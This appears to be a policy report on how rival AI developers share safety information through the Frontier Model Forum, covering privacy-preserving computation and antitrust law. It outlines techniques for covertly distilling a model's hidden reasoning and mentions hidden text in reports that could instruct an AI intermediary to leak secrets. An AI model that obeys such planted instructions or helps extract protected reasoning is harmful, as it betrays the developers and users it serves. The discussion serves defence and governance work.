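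The agreement covers three categories of information. Vulnerabilities are flaws that let someone get past a model's safeguards, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data. Threats are attempts to break into or manipulate a model. For these, members may share a suspected attacker's identity, the method of attack and the technical traces it leaves. Capabilities of concern are dangerous capabilities, including help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and the ability to act autonomously.

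These categories limit what members may send. In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published a second list, which limits what members may do with the information they receive.

| Permitted use | What a recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve its detection of attackers and build profiles of them |
| Safe development of models | Change its safety training, for example with synthetic data that covers a known gap |
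| Incident response | Prepare procedures for particular threats |
| Model evaluations | Design tests and practice attacks that look for safety risks |
| Safeguards | Strengthen its defences against known attacks |
| Safety research | Study safety and support independent evaluations |
| Safety guidance development | Write internal policies and compliance procedures |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Spot odd behaviour, unauthorised access or misuse |
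| Vulnerability assessments | Find and repair weaknesses in its own systems |

The list of permitted uses doesn't include winning customers. The entry on safe development is probably the most permissive, because it lets a company use a rival's findings to train its own models as long as the purpose is safety. A model that resists jailbreaks is also easier to sell to a bank, and no wording could separate the safety benefit from the commercial one.

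Information about capabilities of concern is harder to confine to safety work. A member that learns what a rival's unreleased model can do may properly write a test for the same ability. But if its research managers move staff towards developing that ability six months later, nobody outside the company could prove why. The Forum has named no penalty for misuse. Sharing is voluntary, so a member that suspects a rival of misuse can stop contributing, but that would also deprive the four members it doesn't suspect of its information.

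The rules on permitted uses also bind only the recipient of a report. A company that discovers a flaw on its own can still tell anyone, and this mattered in June 2026. Anthropic had just launched Fable 5, a safeguarded version of Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its hacking skills. Fortune (2026) reported that within days, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak that they said gave users information they could use in a cyberattack. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, but the matter also reached the White House through a call that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, already had scheduled.

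Fortune traces the government's crackdown on Anthropic's models to Amazon's discovery of the jailbreak. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, the administration kept export controls on Mythos and Fable for 18 days. Briefing a government isn't one of the nine uses, so the list would not have permitted Amazon to report the jailbreak to the government if it had learned of it through the Forum. The list didn't apply because Amazon found the jailbreak itself, and the agreement doesn't protect members from what rivals discover about their products on their own.

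### What the members have sent each other

The Forum began with information that was already public. Before the agreement, it briefed members on jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and on OpenAI's reports about people misusing its models, and made sure the right researchers at the other companies heard about them. This was useful because a published paper can easily go unread, but companies didn't have to share any secrets.

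In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that members had successfully shared the information their agreement covers. It mentioned security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and improved safety protocols. The word "repositories" suggests collections of attacks, so at least one member seems to have shared more than occasional examples. The Forum also used the exchange to produce guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, which either a legitimate scientist or a would-be attacker might write. Three months later, it said shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but it did not describe any.

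None of the examples clearly comes from the third category, dangerous capabilities. The Forum's statement covers all three categories, so members may well have exchanged this kind of information. But the public doesn't know whether any company has ever warned the others about an unreleased model.

Much else about the exchange is private:

- The text of the agreement.
- The number of reports, and which members sent them.
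- Whether a member that contributes nothing still receives everything.
- Whether a sender can stay anonymous, or choose which members receive its report.
- What happens to a member that misuses a report.

Some of this secrecy is sensible, because a list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. That reason doesn't apply to the number of reports each member sends. If the Forum had passed on 120 reports in its first year, each member might have sent 20, or one member might have sent 115 and the others one each. The first would be a healthy exchange, but in the second, one company would be supplying its rivals almost alone. If the model of contribution in the previous section is right, that company would eventually tire of it. The Forum's public statements are consistent with either case.

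A low count wouldn't necessarily mean failure. The Forum deliberately kept the scope narrow so that the technical teams working on a problem receive only what they can act on, and Meserole advised Congress to favour "signal rather than volume". Under the Forum's scheme, companies share near misses and early warning signs voluntarily, and report serious incidents to a government authority under legal rules. The Forum argues that companies would tell rivals less about near misses if doing so automatically required them to report to the government. That is plausible, but the scheme leaves each company free to decide whether to share early warnings, which arrive while there is still time to act.

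By late November 2026 the Forum had also started to address how urgently a recipient should treat a report. The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* sets out a method for scoring jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities. An assessor scores how much capability the jailbreak adds, how wide a range of abilities it unlocks, how easily an attacker could use it and how easily someone else could discover it. The combined scores determine the jailbreak's tier.

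A common scale would limit a broker's discretion in one of the decisions where it could most easily show favouritism. It could also have helped in June, when Amazon and Anthropic had no agreed way to say how bad the Fable jailbreak was. It will work only if different assessors give similar scores, which the Forum says it still has to test. A developer has a reason to score jailbreaks of its own model leniently, and its rivals have a reason to score them harshly. Five of the Forum's six members supplied supportive statements for the launch. The exception was Meta, though its absence may mean nothing. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026.

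### Who runs the exchange

The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for trade associations and other business leagues. The Forum says that member fees fund it and that an operating board of members' representatives oversees its executive director. Organisations of this type may lobby, but the Forum has a policy against it. Meserole followed that policy in June 2026, telling Congress that the testimony would not advocate particular measures, but did ask for clearer guidance on what companies may share.

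The Frontier Model Forum is small. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* gives its revenue as $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. If the six members paid equal shares of the later figure, each would have paid $500,000. Between 55% and 61% of spending in those years went to programmes, which include the information exchange as well as work on biological risks, cybersecurity and the safety policies that developers write for themselves. With this budget, the Forum probably can't test every reported jailbreak on six companies' models. It would then have to rely on recipients to find out whether a report is true, and it would have little independent knowledge with which to challenge a sender.

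Each member has one seat on the board, and no director comes from outside the member companies. Four of the six directors have titles in policy or public affairs: Anthropic's head of global affairs, Google DeepMind's head of frontier policy and public affairs, Meta's director of AI policy and governance, and OpenAI's head of national security policy. The others are Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer and a director at Amazon's cloud business. This helps the exchange because people in such jobs are unlikely to be designing the next model and would get less commercial use out of a technical report than an engineer would. But their job is to represent their employers' interests.

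When it launched in July 2023, the Frontier Model Forum promised to set up an advisory board "over the coming months", with people from diverse backgrounds, to help guide its strategy. VOI's *Artificial Intelligence Security Forum Launches First Director, Chris Meserole* reported that the Forum repeated the promise that October, when it appointed Meserole. More than three years after the launch, there is no sign of the board. The annual report lists only the six company directors, the Forum's September 2026 account of its governance mentioned only the executive director and the operating board, and its list of announcements contains nothing about advisers. The founders may have dropped the idea or consulted people informally, but no outsider has a known, standing role that would let them notice if the exchange favoured someone.

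### Who may join

To join the Forum, a company must meet three criteria. It must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must demonstrate a track record of safety through documents, review processes and research. It must also clearly intend to contribute to the Forum, and this criterion comes closest in the published rules to requiring members to contribute as well as benefit.

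The first criterion depends on what counts as a frontier model. The Forum defines this as a general-purpose model that outperforms all other models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. The comparison may use ordinary performance benchmarks or tests of dangerous capabilities. Suppose the best model in wide use a year ago scores 70 on such tests and today's leader scores 95. A company whose new model scores 75 still has a frontier model, even though it is far behind the leader. The Forum chose this generous definition to include more companies that could contribute.

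Quite a few companies outside the Forum seem to qualify by this standard. Meserole told Congress that leading foreign models used to trail American ones by 12 to 18 months and now trail by perhaps four to six. A developer six months behind should comfortably pass a 12-month test, so the best Chinese developers probably meet the technical criterion. The other two criteria leave more room for judgement, and the published version sets no threshold for safety records. Whatever the benchmarks show, the current members seem very unlikely to send collections of jailbreaks to companies they accuse of copying their models.

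Some American developers are missing too. Just Security points out that the Forum doesn't include Elon Musk's SpaceXAI or any start-up or smaller company. This doesn't prove that the Forum excluded them, since a company may not want to join, and small ones can less easily afford the legal review that sharing information with rivals requires.

In February 2026 the Forum said it intended to try out the exchange with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, but by early December it had not announced any participants. Its *Publications* page lists no new member after Amazon and Meta. Meserole is still in charge, and the three categories are the same as in March 2025. Stan reported that three members are planning a separate body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. That plan has not visibly changed the exchange.

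### The distillation case

The hardest public test of the exchange so far has concerned distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires similar abilities. Developers legitimately distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) covers covert distillation by outsiders, usually in breach of the developer's terms of service. The Forum treats this as a safety problem because the copy can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. It is also a commercial problem, because the copier spends little to get abilities that the developer paid a great deal to create.

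Copiers mainly target the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out on the way to an answer. Developers usually hide the full text from users, but a copier can get around this in several ways. It can ask the model to solve hard problems and show every step. It can submit its own reasoning and ask for corrections, which gradually reveal how the model would have approached the problem. Or it can have the model grade answers and explain the grades in detail. With enough of these responses, the copier can train a second model to reason the same way.

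A mathematics teacher might make all three requests in one afternoon, so detection is difficult. Pooling information could make it easier. Suppose a copier opens 300 accounts with each of three developers and asks a believable number of questions from each account. Each developer sees 300 customers who perhaps ask slightly too many algebra questions. If the three compared network addresses and patterns of prompts, they might find that the same operation was behind all 900 accounts. Just Security cites a similar list of useful signs from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, including account details and hashed prompts (scrambled versions that companies can match without reading the originals).

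Members whose models are being copied all lose to the same outsider, so distillation should be an easy case for sharing information. In the earlier model, a member loses little by helping a rival stop copiers, and may even protect itself, since a copier needs only one good source. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each spoke publicly about distillation campaigns in February 2026, and the Forum published its brief on 23 February. The brief describes methods and targets but proposes no joint response.

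On 6 April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) cited unnamed people familiar with the matter in reporting that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation attempts. Ten days later, the acting head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division cautioned AI companies about sharing information and collaborating, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

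Meserole later gave Congress a much less impressive account of the Forum's work. He testified on 4 June that the Forum had needed a "fairly conservative approach" under antitrust law even to discuss how to identify distillation, and that it had not discussed how to counter distillation at all (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*).

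The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Bloomberg's headline describes the companies as uniting to combat copying, but the activity Bloomberg reports is detection. Meserole's answer also implies that some discussion of detection took place, within limits set by lawyers. Most likely, the three companies exchanged some signs for recognising a copier, and each then decided alone what to do about the accounts it found. A company needs no permission from rivals to block a customer on its own evidence. But agreeing with rivals to block the same customer, or to hold back a model so that nobody can copy it, is a joint decision about whom to serve and what to sell, which the list of permitted uses does not cover.

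It is also possible that the three companies shared more in April and cut back after the Justice Department's warning, or that Bloomberg's sources exaggerated. Meserole's testimony deserves a lot of weight because Meserole was under oath and knows what the Forum does. But Meserole was also asking Congress for clearer guidance on distillation, and so had some reason to emphasize the legal obstacle. Just Security goes further, stating that American companies "are not collaborating with each other" to stop distillation, but the testimony it relies on supports the narrower claim that members have not discussed countermeasures. Its writers had previously drafted a legislative proposal on the subject and contributed to the bill they recommend.

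Through the exchange, members recognised that they faced the same attacker, but they did not respond jointly. Their interests were unusually well aligned in this case, so rivalry doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle.

Bloomberg's report also names only three of the six members. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft may have taken part without being mentioned. If they did not, some members can use the Forum's channel without including the others, and a full member of the exchange could miss the most important reports.

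### How neutral the exchange is

On paper, the Forum does well on neutrality of rules. All six companies signed the same agreement, the same categories and uses apply to each, and each has one director. But outsiders don't have the agreement's text, so they can't rule out an exception for a particular member. Even if the terms are the same for every member, they might let a sender choose which members receive its information.

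The evidence on neutrality of interest is weaker but still favourable. The Forum sells no models, and all six competitors fund it and supply its directors. This is the weaker kind of impartiality that Simmel described. It would be more convincing if the Forum published each member's share of the fees, because a body that receives $500,000 from each of six companies depends less on any one of them than it would if one gave $2 million.

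There is almost no public evidence about whether the exchange is neutral in its effects. The only contributions the Forum has credited to named members are Anthropic and OpenAI material from before the agreement, which both companies had already published. If those two also send most of the confidential reports, the exchange is helping the other four catch up on safety. That might be good for the public, but the two companies would be entitled to know about it.

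The Forum could reveal much more without helping attackers. Each year, it could publish the number of reports, how many members sent at least one, how many reports recipients could reproduce, and how long a typical report took to arrive. It should probably leave out company names, because a company that reported 40 flaws would look careless beside one that reported none, and would have a reason to report fewer the next year. These figures wouldn't show which members gained most, because that depends on what each already knew, and members are unlikely to disclose that.

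## Removing what would help a rival before information is passed on

The Frontier Model Forum limits what a member may do with a rival's report, but a member could ignore the limit without anyone finding out. An intermediary can also alter the information before passing it on, so that it contains less to misuse. It can do this in four main ways.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | How it fails |
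|---|---|---|---|
| Removing names | A report | The report without its sender or model | The remaining details identify the sender |
| Delaying | A report | The same report, later | The warning arrives after the harm |
| Averaging | One figure from each firm | A total or average | Members subtract their own figures |
| Computing on hidden inputs | Scrambled figures or lists | Only the agreed answer | The answer gives away an input, or an input is false |

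### When the contents give away the name

Suppose a member of a six-company exchange receives a jailbreak prompt with the sender's name removed. The sender must be one of the other five companies, and the member can test the prompt on their public models in perhaps ten minutes. If it works on only one, the member knows whose model has the flaw and can guess that the same company sent the report, since companies mostly test their own models. If it works on all five, the member learns nothing about who sent it.

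Removing names therefore works best for flaws that many models share, which are also the ones rivals most need to hear about. For a flaw in one developer's model, the intermediary can rewrite the report as a general lesson, such as "a model that keeps notes between conversations can be tricked into storing an attacker's instructions". But recipients can't reproduce the flaw from a general lesson, and if only one member sells a model that keeps notes, they can still identify the company.

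Rivals can't run this test on an unreleased model, so its developer stays anonymous for longer. But once the model is released, anyone who kept the report can try the prompt on it.

Delaying a report makes sense when the information's commercial value fades faster than its safety value. A developer that finds a dangerous capability in January, in a model due out in March, could let the intermediary hold the report until launch day, when the release date is no longer a secret. But its rivals would go two months without the warning. Reports of jailbreaks also become less useful as the jailbreaks stop working. If half stopped working every three months, 63% would still work after a two-month delay. So delay seems better suited to yearly statistics than to warnings.

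### Why pilots would not report to the regulator

Aviation has removed names from safety reports for fifty years, after a failed first attempt. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia because its crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. All 92 people aboard died. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

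The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in the spring of 1975. It had received no reports after six months, according to *Safety through confidentiality*, an interview with Linda Connell by AOPA, the American private pilots' association. Connell is a former director of the scheme that replaced the programme. The FAA could fine pilots and suspend their licences, so pilots who reported a mistake were admitting it to the agency that could punish them. Eisenbraun (1980) writes in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* that pilots and others had also helped the FAA with an earlier, supposedly cooperative study of near collisions, and came to believe that it had kept the data to itself and manipulated or left out parts of it.

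The airline pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive the reports. The FAA brought in NASA, which already studied human error in aviation and had no power to punish pilots. NASA was to act as an "honest broker", as it was described at the time. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. The FAA pays for the system and grants the immunity, while NASA sets its policy and runs it.

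The main aviation organisations insisted that airline names and the make and model of aircraft be deleted from the database before they would recommend the scheme to their members. The restriction on make and model evidently didn't last, because NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists a recent search of the database for a particular fault on the Boeing 737. Lifting it was probably the right decision, since a mechanic can do little with a report of a fault on an unnamed aircraft.

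NASA now handles a report as follows:

1. Two analysts read it within five working days and decide whether it calls for an urgent alert.
2. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clear up details.
3. Staff remove everything that could identify the reporter. In the public version, the airport often becomes "ZZZ".
4. NASA returns the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name, which serves as proof of filing.
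5. Staff destroy the original, and the nameless version may go into the public database.

NASA therefore knows, for a short time, who sent each report. An intermediary that never learned the sender's name would be safer against leaks but couldn't ask what the sender meant. The protection also has exceptions. Under the original procedure, NASA passed reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the accident investigators, with the names attached.

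Pilots also get limited immunity in return for filing. If they file within ten days of an unintentional violation and have a clean record for the previous five years, the FAA may still find that they broke a rule but will not fine them or suspend their licences. The immunity originally covered everyone involved in an incident that anyone had reported. Langhorne Bond, who ran the FAA, tried to abolish it in 1979, complaining that it had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in two years, while the FAA had completed 324. He also said the FAA learned almost nothing new from the reports. After protests from the industry and questions from Congress, the two sides settled on protecting only the person who files.

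By April 2026, ASRS had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports. When Connell retired in 2018, ASRS had never revealed a reporter's identity. But NASA can't order anyone to fix anything, and only about 7% of the reports reach the public database. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports doesn't measure how often something happens.

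ASRS mostly protects individuals from a regulator. Protecting companies from one another is harder, because there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, compared with many thousands of pilots.

### How rival airlines pool their flight data

The closer parallel is Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which the FAA set up in 2007. Airlines contribute their crews' safety reports and data from flight recorders. The data go to MITRE, a non-profit company that runs research centres for the US government. MITRE says it first had to show the participants that it could protect their data, keep them anonymous and find something useful in them. It has since used the same approach with rival carmakers.

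The US Department of Transportation inspector general's audit *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013) describes how ASIAS worked. Airlines removed the names of crews and companies before sending any data. A board of officials, airlines, manufacturers and unions approved every analysis. Through a secure website, an airline could compare its record with the combined record of similar airlines, but not with any one competitor's. Since each airline could find its own data there, MITRE presumably kept some link between data and airline, which the airlines had to trust it not to misuse.

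Membership grew from 11 airlines in 2007 to 44 in 2013, and those 44 flew 95% of American airline operations. By then MITRE held 136,000 crew reports and recorder data from over 9 million flights. NBAA (2019), the business aviation association, listed 47 airlines and 88 business operators among the program's members, so rival companies have evidently been willing to stay.

The results are harder to judge. Of 76 safety measures that the industry's main safety team had identified since 2007, the auditors traced only 5 to the confidential data. An FAA official quoted by The Washington Times (2013) credited the system with helping 16 major initiatives, a looser standard. The recorder data also covered only about 41% of airline operations, and one airline captured 60–75% of what its aircraft generated because it lacked staff to download the rest. MITRE could spot such gaps but could only ask the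 airline to fix them.

The secrecy also had a drawback. The FAA did not let its own inspectors use the confidential data, and 74% of the surveyed inspectors and analysts who knew of ASIAS thought that seeing national trends would improve their oversight. The FAA official replied that airlines wouldn't hand over the information without secrecy, and both views are probably right.

On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. ASIAS had launched a study of midair collision risk in 2008, according to its *About* page. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) presented the investigators' findings to Congress. One FAA system had recorded aeroplanes and helicopters passing within one nautical mile and 400 feet of each other about 390 times a month in the area. ASIAS had access to these data but did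 not actively monitor them. The airline was a member of ASIAS but couldn't see the data, and the army wasn't a member.

Helicopter operators were largely unaware that their aircraft had been setting off collision warnings in airliners. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures. The investigators blamed the lack of any process for telling the parties involved, not the removal of names. Still, a nameless report that a helicopter came too close is only mildly useful to everybody. The operator of that helicopter is in the best position to act on it, so somebody has to know which operator it was. An AI intermediary could send its members a nameless version of a report and privately tell the affected developer that the flaw is in its model.

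### What three firms can learn from a total

Averaging looks safer than removing names, because no individual report leaves the intermediary. With few firms, this is largely an illusion.

Suppose developers A, B and C had 12, 7 and 5 serious security incidents last quarter, and the intermediary announces only the total, 24. A subtracts its own 12 and learns that B and C had 12 between them. In the same way, B learns that A and C had 17, and C learns that A and B had 19. If A and B share their counts with each other, they can subtract 19 from 24 and learn that C had exactly 5. Publishing the average, 8, instead would reveal just as much, because anyone who knows there are three developers can multiply it by three to get the total.

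More members help, but not always:

- If one firm is much larger than the rest, the total is nearly that firm's own figure. With incidents of 200, 5 and 3, the firm with 5 subtracts it from 208 and gets 203, which is within 2% of the largest firm's number.
- If a fourth developer joins and the total rises from 24 to 33 while the others' figures barely change, the newcomer had about 9.
- If five of six members collude, they learn the sixth's figure exactly, however carefully the intermediary guards it.

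Competition authorities have used minimum numbers of contributors as a legal safeguard, but arithmetic provides no number that is always safe.

The intermediary could add random noise to the total, so that subtraction gives only a rough estimate. Differential privacy is the formal version of this idea. Noise can hide one firm's figure among many and still leave the total useful, but there are few frontier developers. If a firm's figure can be anything from 0 to 20, one common setting adds noise with a standard deviation of about 28. That much noise would obscure a total of 24, but it would hardly affect a total of 9,600 from 1,200 firms averaging 8 incidents each.

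An average is also useful only if the firms count the same thing. After the Washington collision, ASIAS supplied estimates of how often aircraft had come too close. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) notes that the initial and later estimates conflicted. There was no standard definition of a close encounter. Six AI developers would have the same problem if each defined a serious incident differently.

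### Adding up numbers that nobody sees

The methods described so far require the intermediary to see everything before it removes anything. Secure multi-party computation, which cryptographers have developed since the 1980s, lets firms compute a joint result without showing their inputs to anyone, including an intermediary.

Suppose three developers want to find the total of their numbers, 12, 7 and 5. Each developer splits its number into three random-looking shares. It picks two shares at random from 0 to 99 and chooses the third so that the last two digits of the sum of all three equal its number. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other developers.

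| | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C | Sum | Last two digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's 12 | 61 | 88 | 63 | 212 | 12 |
| B's 7 | 34 | 15 | 58 | 107 | 07 |
| C's 5 | 90 | 72 | 43 | 205 | 05 |
| Last two digits of each column | 85 | 75 | 64 | 224 | 24 |

Each developer adds up the column of shares it holds and announces the last two digits. The announced numbers are 85, 75 and 64. They add up to 224, and the last two digits, 24, are the total. A has seen B's share of 34 but can't learn anything about B's number from that share alone, because B could have produced a 34 whatever its number was.

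The small-numbers problem remains. A can still subtract its 12 from the total of 24 to learn that B and C had 12 between them, and A and B together can still work out that C had 5. No cryptography can prevent this, because they need only the answer and their own figures. The remedy is to compute a less revealing answer, such as only whether the total exceeds 20. A would then learn that B and C had more than 8 incidents between them, and little else. An ordinary intermediary could give the same answer, but it would have to see all three numbers.

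### Comparing lists of suspects

Developers that suspect the same outsider of distilling their models might want to compare lists of accounts without revealing the rest of their customers. Exchanging hashed (scrambled) entries is not enough. If the entries are ten-digit phone numbers, there are only ten billion possibilities, so a computer that can hash a billion a second could hash them all in ten seconds and use the results to identify every entry on a rival's list.

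Private set intersection prevents this with secret keys. In one version:

1. A and B turn each account's details into a number by the same public method.
2. A raises its numbers to a secret power, B raises its own to a different secret power, and they exchange the results.
3. Each raises the other's numbers to its own secret power, and they compare.

An account on both lists ends up as the same number because the order of the powers doesn't matter. For example, (2³)⁵ and (2⁵)³ are both 32,768. In practice, the developers keep only the remainder after dividing by a very large prime, which makes it infeasible to work backwards to the secret power.

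If A lists 1,000 accounts, B lists 800 and 40 match, A learns which 40 they are and how long B's list is. But A could cheat by entering all of its customers, and would then find out which of them B suspects. If both entered all their customers, they would learn which ones they share, which is more useful for sales than for security. Limiting the length of the lists would reduce the problem. The method also finds only exact matches, so it will miss a copier who gives each developer a different phone number and e-mail address.

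### Sugar beet and salaries

These methods have worked in practice among parties with good reasons to distrust one another. In January 2008, about 1,200 Danish farmers traded rights to grow sugar beet for Danisco, the country's only sugar processor. Each farmer stated how much they would buy or sell at each possible price. If Danisco had seen these bids, it could have learned which farmers could grow beet cheaply and used that in later negotiations. The farmers also had reservations about their own association, because some of them owed it money.

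The computation therefore ran on three servers, one each for Danisco, the growers' association and the researchers. The servers worked on shares of the bids and revealed the price at which supply matched demand. Peter Bogetoft, Ivan Damgård and colleagues, who built the system, reported that the computation took about half an hour and that rights to about 25,000 tonnes were traded. No server could read a bid alone, but any two could together, so the farmers were relying on Danisco, their association and the researchers not to collude.

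In Boston, a council set up by the city wanted to measure the gap between men's and women's pay, but employers were reluctant to hand over payroll data that could embarrass them or invite lawsuits. Researchers at Boston University wrote a web page that split each figure into two random-looking parts, one readable only by the university and the other only by the council. In the 2017 round, which covered 114 employers and about 167,000 workers, women earned 76 cents for every dollar men earned. The university and the council could still have recovered each employer's figures by combining their parts.

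The farmers' auction relied less on participants' honesty than the Boston salary reporting did. A farmer who entered a false bid risked having to trade at a price they didn't want, so the auction's rules largely deterred false bids. Boston employers could enter flattering salaries without risk, and nobody could inspect the entries. Developers reporting their security incidents would be in the same position as those employers.

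### An AI model as the trusted party

If two security teams described the same jailbreak in different words, private set intersection would find no match, but a language model could read both reports and recognise that they describe the same attack. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (2025), by researchers at Google, proposes using a capable model as the trusted third party for tasks like this. The model would have limits on its inputs and outputs, so that it might answer only "same" or "different". It would also have explicit controls on where information flows, and would keep no memory afterwards.

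Cryptography could in principle hide the reports even from the computer running the model, but it would take an enormous amount of computation. Puma, an earlier system, took around five minutes to produce one token, a fragment of a word, with a fairly small model. The Google researchers accept weaker guarantees to make their system practical, and *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) continues this line of work.

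The rivals themselves make the most capable models. If A's model is used to decide whether B's report deserves an urgent warning, B will wonder whether A trained it to favour A. The members could check for crude favouritism by swapping the company names in a thousand test reports and seeing whether the verdicts change, but this would miss a subtler bias, such as one triggered by the style of a company's reports. They could also require models from several members to agree, or choose a model from a company outside the group. An outsider's model may be worse at the job, but sorting reports probably doesn't need the best model. A report could also contain hidden text that instructs the model to reveal the other side's secrets, so restricting the output to one word is a sensible precaution whoever made the model.

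Members would also need proof that the agreed model was the one running. A trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer chip, can provide some proof. It runs a program that the computer's owner can't read or change, and it can issue a signed statement of which program it is running. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked this kind of hardware protection for AI systems fourth among their security priorities and information sharing second.

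*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining such hardware with AI agents to solve an old problem in selling ideas. An inventor has to reveal an idea to get paid for it, but a buyer who has seen it no longer needs to pay. Each side therefore sends an agent into the sealed environment, where the seller's agent reveals everything, the buyer's agent inspects it, and they negotiate. If they agree, the hardware releases the idea and the payment together; otherwise, the buyer doesn't get the idea. Developers A and B could use a similar arrangement to find out whether A's new attack works on B's unreleased model. B wouldn't see the attack, nor A the model, unless both agreed.

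Stephenson and colleagues allow for agents that make mistakes, and find that a cap on the buyer's budget and a minimum price for the seller preserve most of the benefit. They also find that the hardware fully protects ideas only up to a certain value, above which the seller should reveal only part of the idea. Breaking into a sealed chip is difficult but not impossible. In 2018, researchers extracted secrets from Intel's version with an attack called Foreshadow. A secret worth $1 million may be safe in hardware that costs $10 million to break, but the details of an unreleased frontier model could be worth far more than $10 million.

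The agents must also know that they are in a sealed environment. In the experiment reported in *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026), the seller's agent read a description of the secure hardware in its instructions. Anyone could write the same description for an agent running on an ordinary computer, so the developers themselves should check the hardware's signed statement before sending an agent in.

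### What the computation cannot check or choose

Secure computation can remove the intermediary's need to see the raw information. As long as the parties running the computation don't collude, the intermediary can't leak a member's secrets or use them to favour someone. But members can still enter false figures. If C enters 0 incidents instead of 5, the announced total is 19, and A and B believe it. Only C knows to add back the missing 5 and get the correct total of 24.

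Cryptographic proofs can show that company C's hidden number lies between 0 and 100, or that it matches a number an auditor signed earlier. But the auditor must have looked at C's records before signing, so the proof doesn't remove the need for an inspection. Recipients can test a jailbreak themselves, but to trust a count of incidents or a claim about an unreleased model, they need either an inspector or a sender with a reason to tell the truth.

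Somebody also has to choose the questions, because one that looks harmless may help a rival or an attacker. If the members approve a computation of the total for A, B and C, and a week later approve one for A and B alone, the two answers together reveal C's number. Naming the developer with the most unrepaired flaws reveals no figures, but competitors could use it to win customers and attackers could use it to choose whom to attack. The software will answer any of these questions accurately. ASIAS left such choices to its board, on which the airlines had seats. AI developers would need a similar body even if they never showed their data to anyone.

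## What competition law lets an intermediary pass on

A board that chooses which questions an exchange may answer also has to know which answers are lawful. The members can't make an answer lawful by consenting to it, because competition law protects their customers and excluded rivals, who have no seat on the board. In the United States, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, the central rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade".

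### Two ways of judging an agreement

Section 1 applies only to agreements. A developer that postpones a model after reading about a rival's accident has not agreed to anything, so it does not violate Section 1. If two developers promise each other to postpone, they have an agreement, and a court will judge it in one of two ways.

Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output are usually illegal *per se*, which means that courts don't ask whether they did any harm, and good intentions are no defence. Courts judge most other agreements under the more lenient "rule of reason", asking whether the benefits to competition outweigh the damage. Exchanges of information normally fall under this rule. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court accepted that exchanges between competitors can make a market work better. Whether an exchange is legal depends mainly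 on how concentrated the industry is and what kind of information the companies share.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) share federal enforcement of competition law. State attorneys general can also sue, and so can private parties, who receive three times their losses if they win. An intermediary that has satisfied the federal agencies could therefore still face a class action from its members' subscribers.

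### Why a go-between doesn't make an exchange lawful

In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), 18 companies made about 90% of the cardboard boxes shipped from plants in the American south-east. A company would ask a competitor for the latest price it had quoted to a particular customer, and the competitor would answer because it expected the same in return. No company had promised to charge a set price, but the Supreme Court still found the exchange illegal because, with few sellers and nearly identical boxes, sharing prices tended to keep them uniform.

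*Todd v. Exxon* (2001) involved a similar exchange through a consultant. Fourteen oil companies told the consultant what they paid their professional staff, and it combined the figures and sent them back. An employee sued, claiming that this held salaries down. A trial judge dismissed the case, but a federal appeals court revived it, noting allegations that the figures were current, that some averages covered as few as three companies, that the companies met to discuss the results, and that employees never saw them. The ruling decided only that the case could go ahead. Still, using a consultant did not get the case thrown out, and the allegations give an intermediary a list of things to avoid.

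The intermediary can also become the hub of a "hub-and-spoke" agreement. The spokes are its separate dealings with each company, and the rim is an understanding among the companies themselves. In the 1990s the retailer Toys "R" Us persuaded toy makers, one at a time, to keep popular toys out of discount warehouse clubs. Each maker wanted assurance that its rivals would do the same, and the retailer passed those assurances along. In 2000 an appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that this amounted to an agreement among the toy makers. An AI intermediary passes on the same sort of assurance if it tells developer A that developer B will postpone a release if A does. If it only forwards a jailbreak, each developer remains free to decide what to do.

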